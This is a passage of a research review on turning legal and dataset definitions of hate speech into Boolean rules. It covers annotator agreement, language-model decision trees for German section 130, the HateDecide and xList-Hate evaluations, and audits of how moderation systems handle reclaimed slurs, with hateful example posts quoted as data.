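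| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

A post counted as punishable whenever it had a relevant target and either kind of incitement. Nobody interpreted anything after answering the questions, so any disagreement about the final label has to come from disagreement about the group or the conduct. Zufall and colleagues therefore can't be quite right when they read these figures as showing that people agree on the facts, meaning the group and the conduct, and disagree on the interpretation.

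Combining uncertain answers with AND lowers kappa by itself, and this accounts for most of the drop. A preprint with the same title (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) gives the label counts after a legal expert had settled the disagreements. About 26% of the entries had a listed group, about 13% had inciting conduct and 4% were punishable. Suppose two people label 1,000 posts at those rates, so that each finds a listed group in 260 posts and incitement in 130. With the laypeople's kappas of 0.52 and 0.56, they agree on about 168 of the 260 and 80 of the 130. If the answers to the two questions are unrelated, each person ends up with about 34 punishable posts, but they have only about 13 in common. Kappa for the final label is then about 0.38, compared with the laypeople's actual 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.40 and 0.42 for the pairs that include the lawyer, compared with actual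 figures of 0.43 and 0.37.

Kappa is also lower when punishable posts are rare, even if the people judging them are just as accurate. Two people who each misjudge a random 3% of posts would have a kappa of 0.88 if half the posts were punishable, but only 0.54 if 4% were.

Interpretation does cause disagreement within the question about inciting conduct, mainly over hatred. Only 14 entries counted as inciting hatred, compared with 120 for violence, so the respectable figures for "any inciting conduct" mostly reflect agreement about violence. The kappa of 0.00 for hatred is weak evidence of disagreement, because at the overall rate the lawyer's 101 posts would contain only one or two that incite hatred. If two people each mark a single post and pick different ones, they agree on 98% of the posts and still get a kappa of about 0. The laypeople's 0.11 is stronger evidence because they labelled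 the whole set. Calls to burn or shoot people are usually recognisable from the words, whereas the German test for hatred requires a guess about intent and effect.

### Training a program on the labels

Zufall and colleagues also trained a German version of BERT, an early language model, in two ways. In the first, a single model learned to predict the final label directly from the text. In the second, separate models learned to answer the individual questions, and the tree combined their answers.

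The direct program reached an F1 of 0.39 on punishable posts, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. The combined version reached 0.42, with a precision of 0.41 and a recall of 0.43. It found more of the punishable posts, but most of those it flagged were not punishable. The whole dataset contains 40 punishable posts, so a difference of 0.03 in F1 could easily be luck. The main argument for splitting the task is therefore transparency, since a prosecutor can see which answer led to the verdict and correct it.

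On the separate questions, F1 was 0.83 for detecting a group, 0.75 for a listed ground and 0.72 for inciting violence, but 0.11 for inciting hatred and 0.00 for recognising an attack on an individual as a group member. The last two had 14 positive examples each. The direct program wrongly flagged a post that only repeated the word "deport", which has no target, and a demand to castrate gay people, who are not a listed group. It missed a chant about building a metro line from Jerusalem to Auschwitz. People refer to the same group in many ways (a median of 20 per group in this dataset), including sarcastic ones such as "gold pieces" for people of colour.

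### Section 130 and language models

Newer language models have much less trouble with sarcasm and slang, and researchers have since asked them to apply the statute itself. The part of section 130 that matters here punishes incitement to hatred, and calls for violent or arbitrary measures, with three months to five years in prison. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, writes it as three conditions that must all hold:

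Offence ↔ (incites hatred ∨ calls for violent or arbitrary measures) ∧ suited to disturbing the public peace ∧ (protected group ∨ section of the population ∨ individual attacked as a member)

The public-peace condition can reverse a verdict. One post in the dataset describes "German potatoes", a derogatory term for ethnic Germans, as subhuman and demands that they be wiped out. The post is punishable under the EU tree because Germans are a national group and it calls for violence. Von Cossel argues that it is not punishable under section 130. Following a legal commentary, he reasons that a majority doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that a disturbance of the public peace requires. On this reading, German law contains the asymmetry that Facebook's critics wanted, but a programmer who read only the statute would be unlikely to find it in the phrase about public peace.

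In von Cossel's system, a language model answers each basic question with yes or no, using a short note on the relevant case law and commentary. Ordinary code then combines the answers with AND and OR. A legal researcher with no special knowledge of section 130 built the tree in about three hours and refined it in another four or five. For comparison, von Cossel gave the same models one long prompt containing the same definitions and describing the same logic, and had them reach the verdict themselves. The table gives precision and recall on 868 posts from the Zufall dataset.

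| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

With the long prompt, the models caught nearly every punishable post but also flagged many others, apparently because they treated offensive posts as illegal. Most of the models without the tree also flagged Holocaust denial, a crime under a different subsection that they had not been asked to apply. Enforcing the logic in code roughly doubled precision for the three best models. Both versions had the same legal material, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of the formal structure, which clearly helped those models.

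The structure helped the weaker models much less. One wrong "no" on a required condition is enough to clear a punishable post, and GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the punishable posts. Von Cossel also made the test easier by removing the 132 posts on which the two laypeople had disagreed. On 102 posts that an expert had labelled, the best precision with the tree fell to 0.62, though only nine of those posts were punishable. The answer key came from a tree without a public-peace question, so a program that applied section 130 perfectly could be marked wrong on posts like the one about potatoes. Von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, whose method he was testing. His models are also well behind the best current ones, which may need less help from the tree.

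It is less clear how much law a model's prompt should include. Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) ran a test on 150 of the posts that von Cossel describes and found that adding context could make the results worse. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German research competition, found that concrete legal knowledge improved results for insult and defamation under sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code. Worked examples also helped, though the method of choosing them made little difference. Both findings may be right, since the offences differ.

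### Eleven definitions at once

Punishable posts might be rare because the EU's definition is narrow. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) instead used eleven definitions, taken from the Canadian Criminal Code, the human rights codes of four Canadian provinces and territories, and the policies of five social media platforms. Most prohibited similar behaviour, and they differed mainly in which groups they protected. The definitions were joined by OR, so a post counted as a violation if it met any of them, which makes positives more common.

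Ten law students labelled 488 posts, deciding each by a majority vote of at least three students. They found 22 violations, or 4.5%, even though most of the posts came from a collection of comments with high toxicity scores. Twenty posts came from a dataset of implicit hate speech, where nine of them were labelled hateful, but the students found no violations among the twenty. One was a complaint about lending money to people who can be deported at will, which Luo and colleagues classed as discrimination against immigrants but not as hate speech in law. To get enough positive examples, Luo and colleagues had to ask the students to edit harmless posts until the posts broke a rule.

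The students could also answer "unclear", and they did so for 28 posts, more than they found in violation. The EU tree allows only yes or no at each step, so some of the low agreement on hatred may come from people guessing.

### The Rabat test

Some of those unclear posts needed context, which the tree leaves out almost entirely. The United Nations has a test that puts context first. The Rabat Plan of Action, which appears as an appendix to a report by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, concerns the duty under international law to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. UN guidance that the Carter Center reproduces lists six criteria:

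- the context of the expression
- the speaker
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form
- the extent and magnitude of the expression
- the likelihood, including imminence, of action against the group

According to a one-page summary by the International Center for Law and Religion Studies (ICLRS, 2022), a statement should be a crime only if it meets all six criteria, and this threshold is high because limits on free expression must remain exceptional.

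The tree covers content and, through the German definition of inciting, intent. It has no question about the political situation, the speaker's influence, the size of the audience or the chance that somebody will act. Suppose a party leader with a million followers and an anonymous user with four post the same sentence about Muslims during a riot. The tree must give the same answer for both. Under the Rabat test the answers could differ, because the assessor should consider the speaker's standing with the audience, according to ICLRS's *Module 7* (2022). To account for these factors, the predicate would have to be Incites(post, speaker, audience, time).

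The six criteria are hard to write as another formula joined by AND, because it isn't obvious what it would mean for "context" or "speaker" to be true. They are things to weigh, and the test sets no threshold for them. *Hate speech severity assessment*, which the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) derived from the Rabat test, stresses that the assessor needs a deep understanding of the language, culture and politics involved. Adding questions would also increase disagreement, for the same reason that lowered kappa in the Zufall dataset.

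In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three people with training in law or criminology apply the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom to 100 hateful tweets. They worked from the full legislation for about ten hours, without a decision tree. Average kappa was 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for British law, but only 0.19 for Greek law, although the Framework Decision binds both Greece and Italy. Legal training alone evidently doesn't produce the consistency that Zufall and colleagues found among prosecutors, who all worked every day with one statute and its case law.

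One of the tweets called for deporting "them all" and included a hashtag about building a wall. Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive in the words. The third considered when the tweet appeared, the political climate and the wall on the Mexican border, and judged it prosecutable. Korre and colleagues treated neither reading as wrong and concluded that guidelines need to specify whether annotators should consider such background, and under the Rabat test annotators would have to.

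## Four research definitions of hate speech written as Boolean rules

Most programs that detect hate speech learn from datasets of labelled posts, and the researchers who assemble these datasets usually write or borrow a definition instead of using a statute. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) rewrites the definitions behind four English datasets, each as two or three questions joined by a fixed rule. Its evaluation, HateDecide, tests whether language models match a dataset's labels better when they answer these questions than when they decide directly whether a post is hate speech.

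### The definitions and their rules

Over four rounds, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write posts to fool a hate speech classifier, then retrained the classifier on the results. The resulting dataset, called Dynamic here, has about 41,000 entries. Their paper, *Learning from the Worst*, defines hate speech as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as religion or gender. Separate guidance on targets limits this to vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups, and excludes men, white people and heterosexuals.

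Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) is a set of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. About 11,000 crowd workers labeled the comments in a survey for *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020). The survey defined hate speech as hostile or malicious language, driven by prejudice, directed at someone because of actual or perceived innate characteristics.

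For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had annotators sort posts into hate speech, offensive language and normal language. They didn't publish their annotation instructions, so Paschalides and his co-authors used the definition from an earlier project with the same three classes. That definition covers language that expresses hatred towards a social group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members.

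*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 3,728 short test sentences. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected characteristics include age, disability, race, religion and sex.

Three of the definitions, those of MHS, HateXplain and HateCheck, became the same formula:

Hate(p) ↔ Targeting(p) ∧ Abuse(p)

Dynamic needed a longer one:

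Hate(p) ↔ Intent(p) ∧ ( Support(p) ∨ ( InScope(p) ∧ HostileConduct(p) ) )

Dynamic classes a post as hate speech only if its author means the hostility, rather than reporting or rejecting it. The post must also either support a hateful entity or attack an in-scope group through animosity, derogation, dehumanisation or threats. The support clause covers posts that name no victim, so "Hitler was right all along" is hate speech under this rule. Under the shorter formula, a literal reader might decide that the post targets no one.

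The datasets share a formula, but each defines Targeting and Abuse differently. HateCheck's version also requires both conditions to apply to the same target, as the EU offence does. The MHS version does not, so a comment that praises women drivers and then curses the town council could meet both conditions, because it is directed at women because of their sex and it contains malice.

Paschalides and colleagues wrote the questions and rules from each dataset's documentation and finalized them before the test. The datasets' creators never approved the questions or rules.

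### An attack on men under each rule

Suppose a post says that all men are trash and that nobody should ever trust one.

| Dataset | Does the target qualify? | Does the conduct qualify? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | yes, sex is an innate characteristic | yes, prejudiced hostility | hate |
| HateXplain | yes, men are a social group | yes, a group insult | hate |
| HateCheck | yes, sex is a protected characteristic | yes, abuse | hate |
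| Dynamic | no, men are out of scope | yes, dehumanisation | not hate |

The post is intentional and supports no hateful entity, so Dynamic's result depends only on InScope. If the post were about women, all four rules would return "hate". In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) compared the definitions of six datasets and also read Dynamic as excluding dominant groups, and MHS and HateXplain as including them. They had to infer this for HateXplain, because its definition only lists target groups.

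Dynamic thus includes the kind of asymmetry that Danielle Citron found missing from Facebook's rules. Its definition doesn't protect men as men, but it does cover attacks on gay men for being gay. An extra trait can therefore add protection, whereas it could remove protection under Facebook's 2017 rule.

HateCheck's definition covers men, but its test sentences concern only women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A program could therefore miss every attack on men and still get a perfect score. Khurana and her co-authors had to add sentences about men and white people to test for this.

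### Earlier attempts

Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, had already turned Dynamic's guidelines into a structure that a program could fill in. Each kind of violation has a set of slots, and the program looks for words in the post that fill them. Dehumanisation has three slots: a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. A post violates the policy if it fills every slot for at least one kind of violation and the author does not reject the message:

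Violates(p) ↔ ∃v ( AllSlotsFilled(p, v) ) ∧ ¬NegativeStance(p)

"Immigrants are parasites" fills all three slots. "Artists are parasites" leaves the protected characteristic slot empty because being an artist is an occupation, so it does not violate the policy, even if it is insulting.

Crowd workers marked the slots in 3,535 posts, and Calabrese and her co-authors trained a model to do the same. On whether a post was hateful, it reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for a simpler model built on BERT. Calabrese's model reproduced the full set of slots exactly for only 14% of posts. In one post about foxes stealing food, it filled the target slot with "apes", a word not in the post, though the slot structure made the mistake visible.

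*Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023) attached example posts to logical rules so that a neural network could match a new post to a rule even if the wording differed. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) split definitions into components and found that these vary across cultures and domains. HateDecide compares its four definitions using similar components: who can be a target, which identities count, what conduct qualifies and what stance the author takes.

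### Testing the rules

HateDecide focuses on structured decision models. These are language models that take a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and return one answer along with a score for each option. Paschalides and his co-authors compared six configurations of these models with CoPE, a model trained to apply whatever moderation policy it receives; BART, an older general-purpose classifier; and two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. They ran the commercial models with reasoning turned off, so the scores may understate what those models can do.

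They also trained two conventional classifiers on the datasets' own labels. One of these, DistilBERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on. After training on MHS, it scored only 0.43 on Dynamic and 0.27 on HateCheck. The datasets differ in their texts and annotators as well as their definitions, so the definitions alone can't explain this drop.

The main comparisons use the same 12,975 texts across the four test sets and change only the instructions. One comparison adds the dataset's definition, with descriptions of the labels, to a prompt that otherwise only asks the model to classify the text for hate speech. Paschalides and colleagues ran it on the six decision-model configurations and CoPE, giving 28 model-dataset pairs. Adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 pairs and significantly reduced it in another 8. The remaining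 12 were inconclusive.

Including the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of each decision model's answers, but many of the changes cancelled out. A small model based on Qwen3.5-2B changed 19% of its answers on Dynamic, but its macro-F1 moved by less than one point. CoPE, which is designed to follow a supplied policy, scored about two points lower with the definition than without it on each dataset.

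The other comparison is between two ways of applying the Boolean rules. In the direct version, the model returns a verdict, while in the decomposed version it answers the component questions and ordinary code applies the rule. Both versions include the same definition, the rule and an explanation of every question, so the comparison tests whether it helps to have code apply the rule instead of the model. The table gives macro-F1 for GPT-6 Sol and for Jev, the strongest decision model on three of the datasets.

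| Dataset | Sol: direct | Sol: decomposed | Jev: direct | Jev: decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.843 |
| MHS | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.682 |
| HateXplain | 0.776 | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| HateCheck | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.960 | 0.957 |

The questions barely changed Sol's score on three datasets but lowered it by nearly six points on HateXplain. Across all ten models on Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, decomposition significantly helped in 6 of 30 cases (20%) and hurt in 11 (37%). On HateCheck, it helped none of the ten models and hurt three.

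Some small models' scores changed a lot. When Qwen3.5-2B decided directly, it called almost every comment hate speech and scored 0.220 on MHS, below the 0.431 it would have scored by calling every comment harmless. With the questions, its score rose to 0.578 and 1,255 of these false alarms were corrected. In 96% of the corrected cases, the model recognised abuse but answered that it was not directed at anyone's identity. Another small model, Decider, fell from 0.730 to 0.390 on HateCheck because the share of hateful sentences it caught dropped from 76% to 17%.

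Adjusting the score threshold could often achieve what the questions did. For three of the decision models, Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled posts to choose how high the direct "hate" score had to be before a post counted as hate speech. Decomposition clearly beat this adjusted threshold in only one of nine cases and clearly lost in three. The gains from decomposition may therefore come largely from changing how readily a model labels posts as hate speech, and much less from better distinguishing hate speech from other posts.

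### Why an explicit rule can do worse

As with the EU offence, errors in the separate answers add up. If a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, all its answers are right in about 90% of cases with two questions (0.95 × 0.95) and about 86% with three.

When a rule joins two conditions with AND, one wrong "no" clears a hateful post, as in von Cossel's tree, but a harmless post that meets neither condition still gets the right verdict after one wrong "yes". AND therefore tends to lower recall and raise precision, as it did for Decider. The same happened to a model called Laya on Dynamic. The share of hateful posts it caught fell from 55% to 28%, most often because it labeled the hostility as not intentional.

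The commercial models showed the opposite pattern. They caught more hateful posts when they answered the questions, but they also raised more false alarms. This may be because each question is easier to satisfy than the whole definition. An insult to a woman may seem to target a member of a group and to demean her, even if her sex has nothing to do with the insult. The definition links those two facts with the word "because", and a rule that combines two separate answers with AND can lose that link.

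These results look worse than von Cossel's for section 130, and the labels probably explain part of the gap. His answer key came from a very similar decision tree, whereas nobody applied Paschalides and colleagues' rules when labelling MHS or HateXplain. Those rules could therefore match the written definition and still disagree with the labels.

There is good evidence that labels depart from definitions. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 of the 1,922 HateXplain test posts, all ones where a new model disagreed with the labels. They judged 335 of these cases problematic, including "normal" posts that insulted people for their identity and "hate speech" posts with no clear target. Because they reviewed only the model's apparent mistakes, they may have been inclined to side with it. But even half that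 number would be a large problem for a test in which differences of a few points matter.

Agreement between annotators also depends on how hard the posts are. When annotators checked Dynamic's labels, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two annotators, was 0.82 in the second round. It fell to 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two rounds, when the annotators took inspiration from real hateful content and wrote more posts with implicit hostility. HateCheck's agreement was 0.93 on a similar scale, but Röttger and colleagues had deliberately left out kinds of speech, such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. They also dropped 173 sentences after checking the labels. Sol's score of 0.976 on HateCheck shows that it can apply a definition to clear cases, but these are not the main difficulty.

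Kennedy and colleagues doubted that a yes-or-no label was the right measure to begin with. They built MHS to place comments on a continuous scale, from support for a group at one end to calls for genocide at the other. Annotators answered ten questions with ordered answers, and a statistical model combined them:

log( P(answer k) / P(answer k−1) ) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the annotator's reluctance to give high answers, and τ is the difficulty of moving up to answer k. For a comment with θ = 1, and with δ and τ both 0, an annotator with α = 0 picks the higher of two neighbouring answers about 73% of the time, and an annotator with α = 2 picks it about 27% of the time. Two annotators can therefore disagree regularly without either being careless, and the model adjusts for this. HateDecide could not use this scale for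 its Boolean rules, so it used the majority answer to the survey's direct question about hate speech and dropped comments without a clear majority of "yes" or "no".

### Agreement with labels and fidelity to a policy

HateDecide therefore cannot measure how faithfully a model follows a written policy. Suppose most annotators of an MHS comment thought an insult to men was harmless and answered "no". A model that applied the MHS definition exactly would answer "yes" and be marked wrong, so it would score lower than one that reproduced the annotators' attitude. Decider scored 0.801 on MHS, 12 points above Sol. But Decider has two billion parameters and was far behind Sol on the clear cases in HateCheck, so it is unlikely to have applied the definition that much better.

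Models with similar scores can also have learned different concepts. Calabrese and colleagues trained one model five times on the same posts, changing only the random starting point. Two of the runs had the same F1 score, 0.81, but on HateCheck's harmless, positive sentences about groups, one got 63% right and the other only 23%. The less accurate run had apparently learned to treat the mention of a group as a sign of hate.

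Khurana and her co-authors tested fidelity more directly, by training models on each dataset and checking them against sentences labelled to fit that dataset's definition. The models did much worse on these sentences than on their own test sets. Those trained on MHS missed many attacks on groups that its definition covers, including men and white people. These models therefore did not match the definition, but the mismatch could have come from the choice of posts, the labelling or the training.

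A proper test would need people to label the same posts under several definitions, with a separate label for each component. HateDecide has component labels for only a few attributes, but the results on those suggest that some predicates are much harder than others. Every decision model scored a macro-F1 above 0.92 at naming the group in a HateCheck sentence, but none scored above 0.54 at sorting Dynamic's posts by type of conduct, such as derogation or dehumanisation. The conduct classes are more uneven, which lowers scores, but the gap is consistent with the results for the EU offence, where annotators agreed much more about the group than about incitement to hatred.

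### Learning the rule from the labels

If fixed rules disagree with the labels, a program could instead learn a rule from them. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, have a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post:

1. Does it target anyone because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory because of that characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
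4. Does it dehumanise or demonise a group?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for exclusion or unequal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to commit violence?
9. Is the speaker serious, and not quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked?

The model answers each of the ten questions separately, without access to the others. The answers can form 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. A standard algorithm then learns a decision tree from a labelled dataset by choosing the questions that best separate posts labelled hateful from the rest. Girón and his co-authors decided against a fixed rule because each dataset follows its own, partly unwritten definition of hate speech, so any single rule would misfit some datasets.

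They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Compared with asking a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model directly, using the checklist with the same model raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.69 to 0.80 on MHS. Most of the other models improved too. These gains look much better than HateDecide's, but the comparison with direct prompting favours the checklist, because its tree had learned from thousands of labelled posts in other datasets and its prompts included worked examples. The direct prompt had neither.

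The learned trees made little use of the question about a protected target, although every definition in this section depends on it. Dehumanisation, threats, slurs, the speaker's seriousness and incitement had the most influence. Girón and colleagues suggest that the question about targets is redundant, because a post can hardly dehumanise a group without targeting it. That is plausible for most posts, but a tree can then classify a post without testing whether the group is protected.

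For example, one tree trained on MHS classifies a post that says, in cruder words, that women are worthless. The model finds an epithet, a serious speaker, no threat, dehumanisation and no scapegoating. The tree returns "hate" because 60% of the training posts with those answers had that label. It also returns "hate" for a post that calls black people dirty and uses a racial slur, because the model gives the same answers, but the dataset labels that post "not hate". Girón and his co-authors call this a clear labelling error. They may be right, but the annotators may have thought that the post's author was black and was using the slur as an insider.

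The ten questions also limit which definitions a tree can learn. "Men are trash" and "women are trash" should get the same ten answers, because the question about targets treats gender as a protected characteristic without distinguishing between the sexes. Any tree would then give both posts the same verdict. Dynamic's definition requires different verdicts, so a tree could not learn to follow it from Dynamic's labels without another question about which groups are in scope.

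## Reclaimed slurs, where the words alone do not decide

If the MHS annotators did picture a black author when they cleared the post with the racial slur, they were treating the slur as reclaimed. Members of a group reclaim a word that outsiders have used against them when they use it among themselves to express solidarity or pride. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) borrows the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between pride reclamation and insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, as with "queer", the word becomes an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, it expresses camaraderie between members but remains unacceptable as a name for the group.

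### The missing arguments

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much a tweet's perceived harm depends on who wrote it. They collected 109 tweets from people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and swapped eight slurs into each one. Gender-queer annotators then judged every sentence twice, first assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur names and then assuming that the writer did not. They judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful under the first assumption and 82.4% under the second.

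A predicate Harmful(text) has one value for each text, so it must be wrong about one of the two authors whenever the right answer depends on who is writing. If both percentages covered the same sentences, the verdict would change with the author for at least 66.9% of them (82.4 − 15.5). If a test set then contained each sentence twice, once from an insider and once from an outsider, a program that reads only the text would get at most about 67% of the posts right (1 − 0.669/2). A better language model couldn't exceed that limit, because the two posts have identical text.

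Part of this gap comes from the definition that Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators. It listed nine kinds of conduct, including pejorative slurs and negative stereotypes, that count as harmful only when an outsider is responsible. Two more count whoever the author is: causing someone reasonable fear of injury, and defending an oppressive system such as sexism. With s for the speaker, the definition is roughly:

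Harmful(text, s) ↔ ( Outsider(s) ∧ ListedConduct(text) ) ∨ CausesFear(text) ∨ DefendsOppression(text)

Annotators who followed it had to be more lenient with insiders. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.80 for insiders and 0.60 for outsiders, although Dorn and colleagues dropped 88 sentences on which two annotators gave opposite answers.

The speaker's identity doesn't settle every case either. Annotators who found an insider's sentence harmful usually did so because the speaker was applying the slur to somebody else. They were more forgiving of outsiders who quoted a slur, recalled an incident, discussed the word itself or defended its target. Insular reclamation also depends on the audience, since a greeting between friends may reach strangers once it is public. The predicate therefore needs arguments for the audience and the purpose, as well as the speaker and the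 target.

The text sometimes supplies part of this information. For more than half of the sentences, both annotators thought the wording implied that the author was an insider, for example because the author wrote "us". But an outsider can also write "us", and has a reason to if the word protects a post from deletion.

### What a platform can find out about the speaker

*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which nineteen teams built programs to decide whether posts used LGBTQ+ terms in a reclaimed way. To test whether public profiles could help, the competition also let the programs read the short biography of each post's author for Italian and Spanish. Adding the biography lowered macro-F1 in 15 of the 24 cases where a direct comparison was possible, and the largest gain was about 0.03. Many biographies contained only generic text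 such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) went further and trained a model to estimate how likely each author was to be LGBTQ+. Their entries still finished below the organisers' simple baseline in both languages. They state that they do not endorse using the model to infer or expose anyone's identity. A platform that used such a model for moderation would infer the sexuality of everyone who typed one of these words. Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying people as trans can endanger those who conceal it for their safety. A platform therefore has good reason not to keep a list of its users' inferred identities, even an accurate one.

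In some languages, programs can still often recognize reclaimed slurs from the words alone. The best Italian program reached a macro-F1 of 0.90 without using biographies, partly because one altered spelling of an Italian slur appeared only in reclaimed posts. The best English score was 0.64, while a program that always answered "not reclaimed" would have scored about 0.48. The English annotators also agreed with each other much less than the Italian ones did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16 compared with 0.60.

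### The 2026 audit

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how existing systems handle reclaimed slurs in English. They used the IYKYK corpus, which has 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (used against gay men) and the b-word (used against women). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Chance and Chang labelled the posts using the majority answer to one question about what kind of reclamation was present if the poster was an insider. They counted posts with either kind as reclaimed (about 59%) and posts with neither as derogatory.

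The audit covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat). It also covered Perspective API, an older Google tool for scoring toxic language that is being retired.

No system agreed well with the annotators. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than the others. WildGuard had the lowest accuracy, 37%, because it flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Always answering "reclaimed" would give 59% accuracy, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with extra definitions in the prompt, did better than that.

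The systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the best was 0.04. Chance and Chang suggest that current systems serve black users worst. This may be true, but the n-word results are weak evidence for it because the annotators hardly agreed. Chance and colleagues report an alpha for whether each slur was reclaimed of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, the same order as the systems' results. A majority vote among people who agree no more often than chance is close to random, so even a perfect system would score badly against it.

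The answer key has another flaw. In British slang the f-word can mean a cigarette, and one post in the corpus is about smoking twenty at once. An annotator who answered "neither" for that post would have counted as calling it derogatory.

Stronger evidence about the n-word comes from a comparison that doesn't use this key. Chance and colleagues had asked the annotators whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, supposing first an insider and then an outsider. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for the post, and took the average gap:

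| Slur | Gap, insider author | Gap, outsider author |
|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word are far more appropriate when the author is an outsider than when the author is black. A platform that relied on these scores would tend to delete black users' posts as if outsiders had written them.

### Which systems a platform can correct

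The four moderation systems represent their policies in different ways, which affects what a platform can do about such errors.

| System | Form of the policy | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | a public taxonomy of 14 hazards | safe or unsafe, and the hazard |
| WildGuard | 13 kinds of harm, used in training | yes-or-no flags with no category |
| Omni-Moderation | public categories, but no visible boundary | a score for each category |
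| ShieldGemma | a written policy in the prompt | the probability of a violation |

LlamaGuard's taxonomy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. On a plain reading, this excludes friendly uses of a slur within the group it targets, yet LlamaGuard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. According to Chance and Chang, a platform cannot steer LlamaGuard or WildGuard with new instructions. WildGuard is also the hardest to diagnose, because its output doesn't identify the kind of harm it found.

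ShieldGemma and the general-purpose models allow what researchers call policy-as-prompt moderation, in which a platform puts its written policy into the prompt and the model applies it. Chance and Chang also got Omni-Moderation to respond to prompts. In principle, a platform can correct these systems by editing a sentence in the prompt.

To test this, Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit but still below the 0.74 that always answering "reclaimed" would have given. But the probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The added sentence therefore worked much like raising the threshold for a violation, as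 the component questions often did in HateDecide.

A longer prompt, written for the general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation, defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It improved the results of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. It also included an instruction to assume that the author was an insider, which the short prompt lacked even though the answer key depended on that assumption. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this instruction rather than the definitions.

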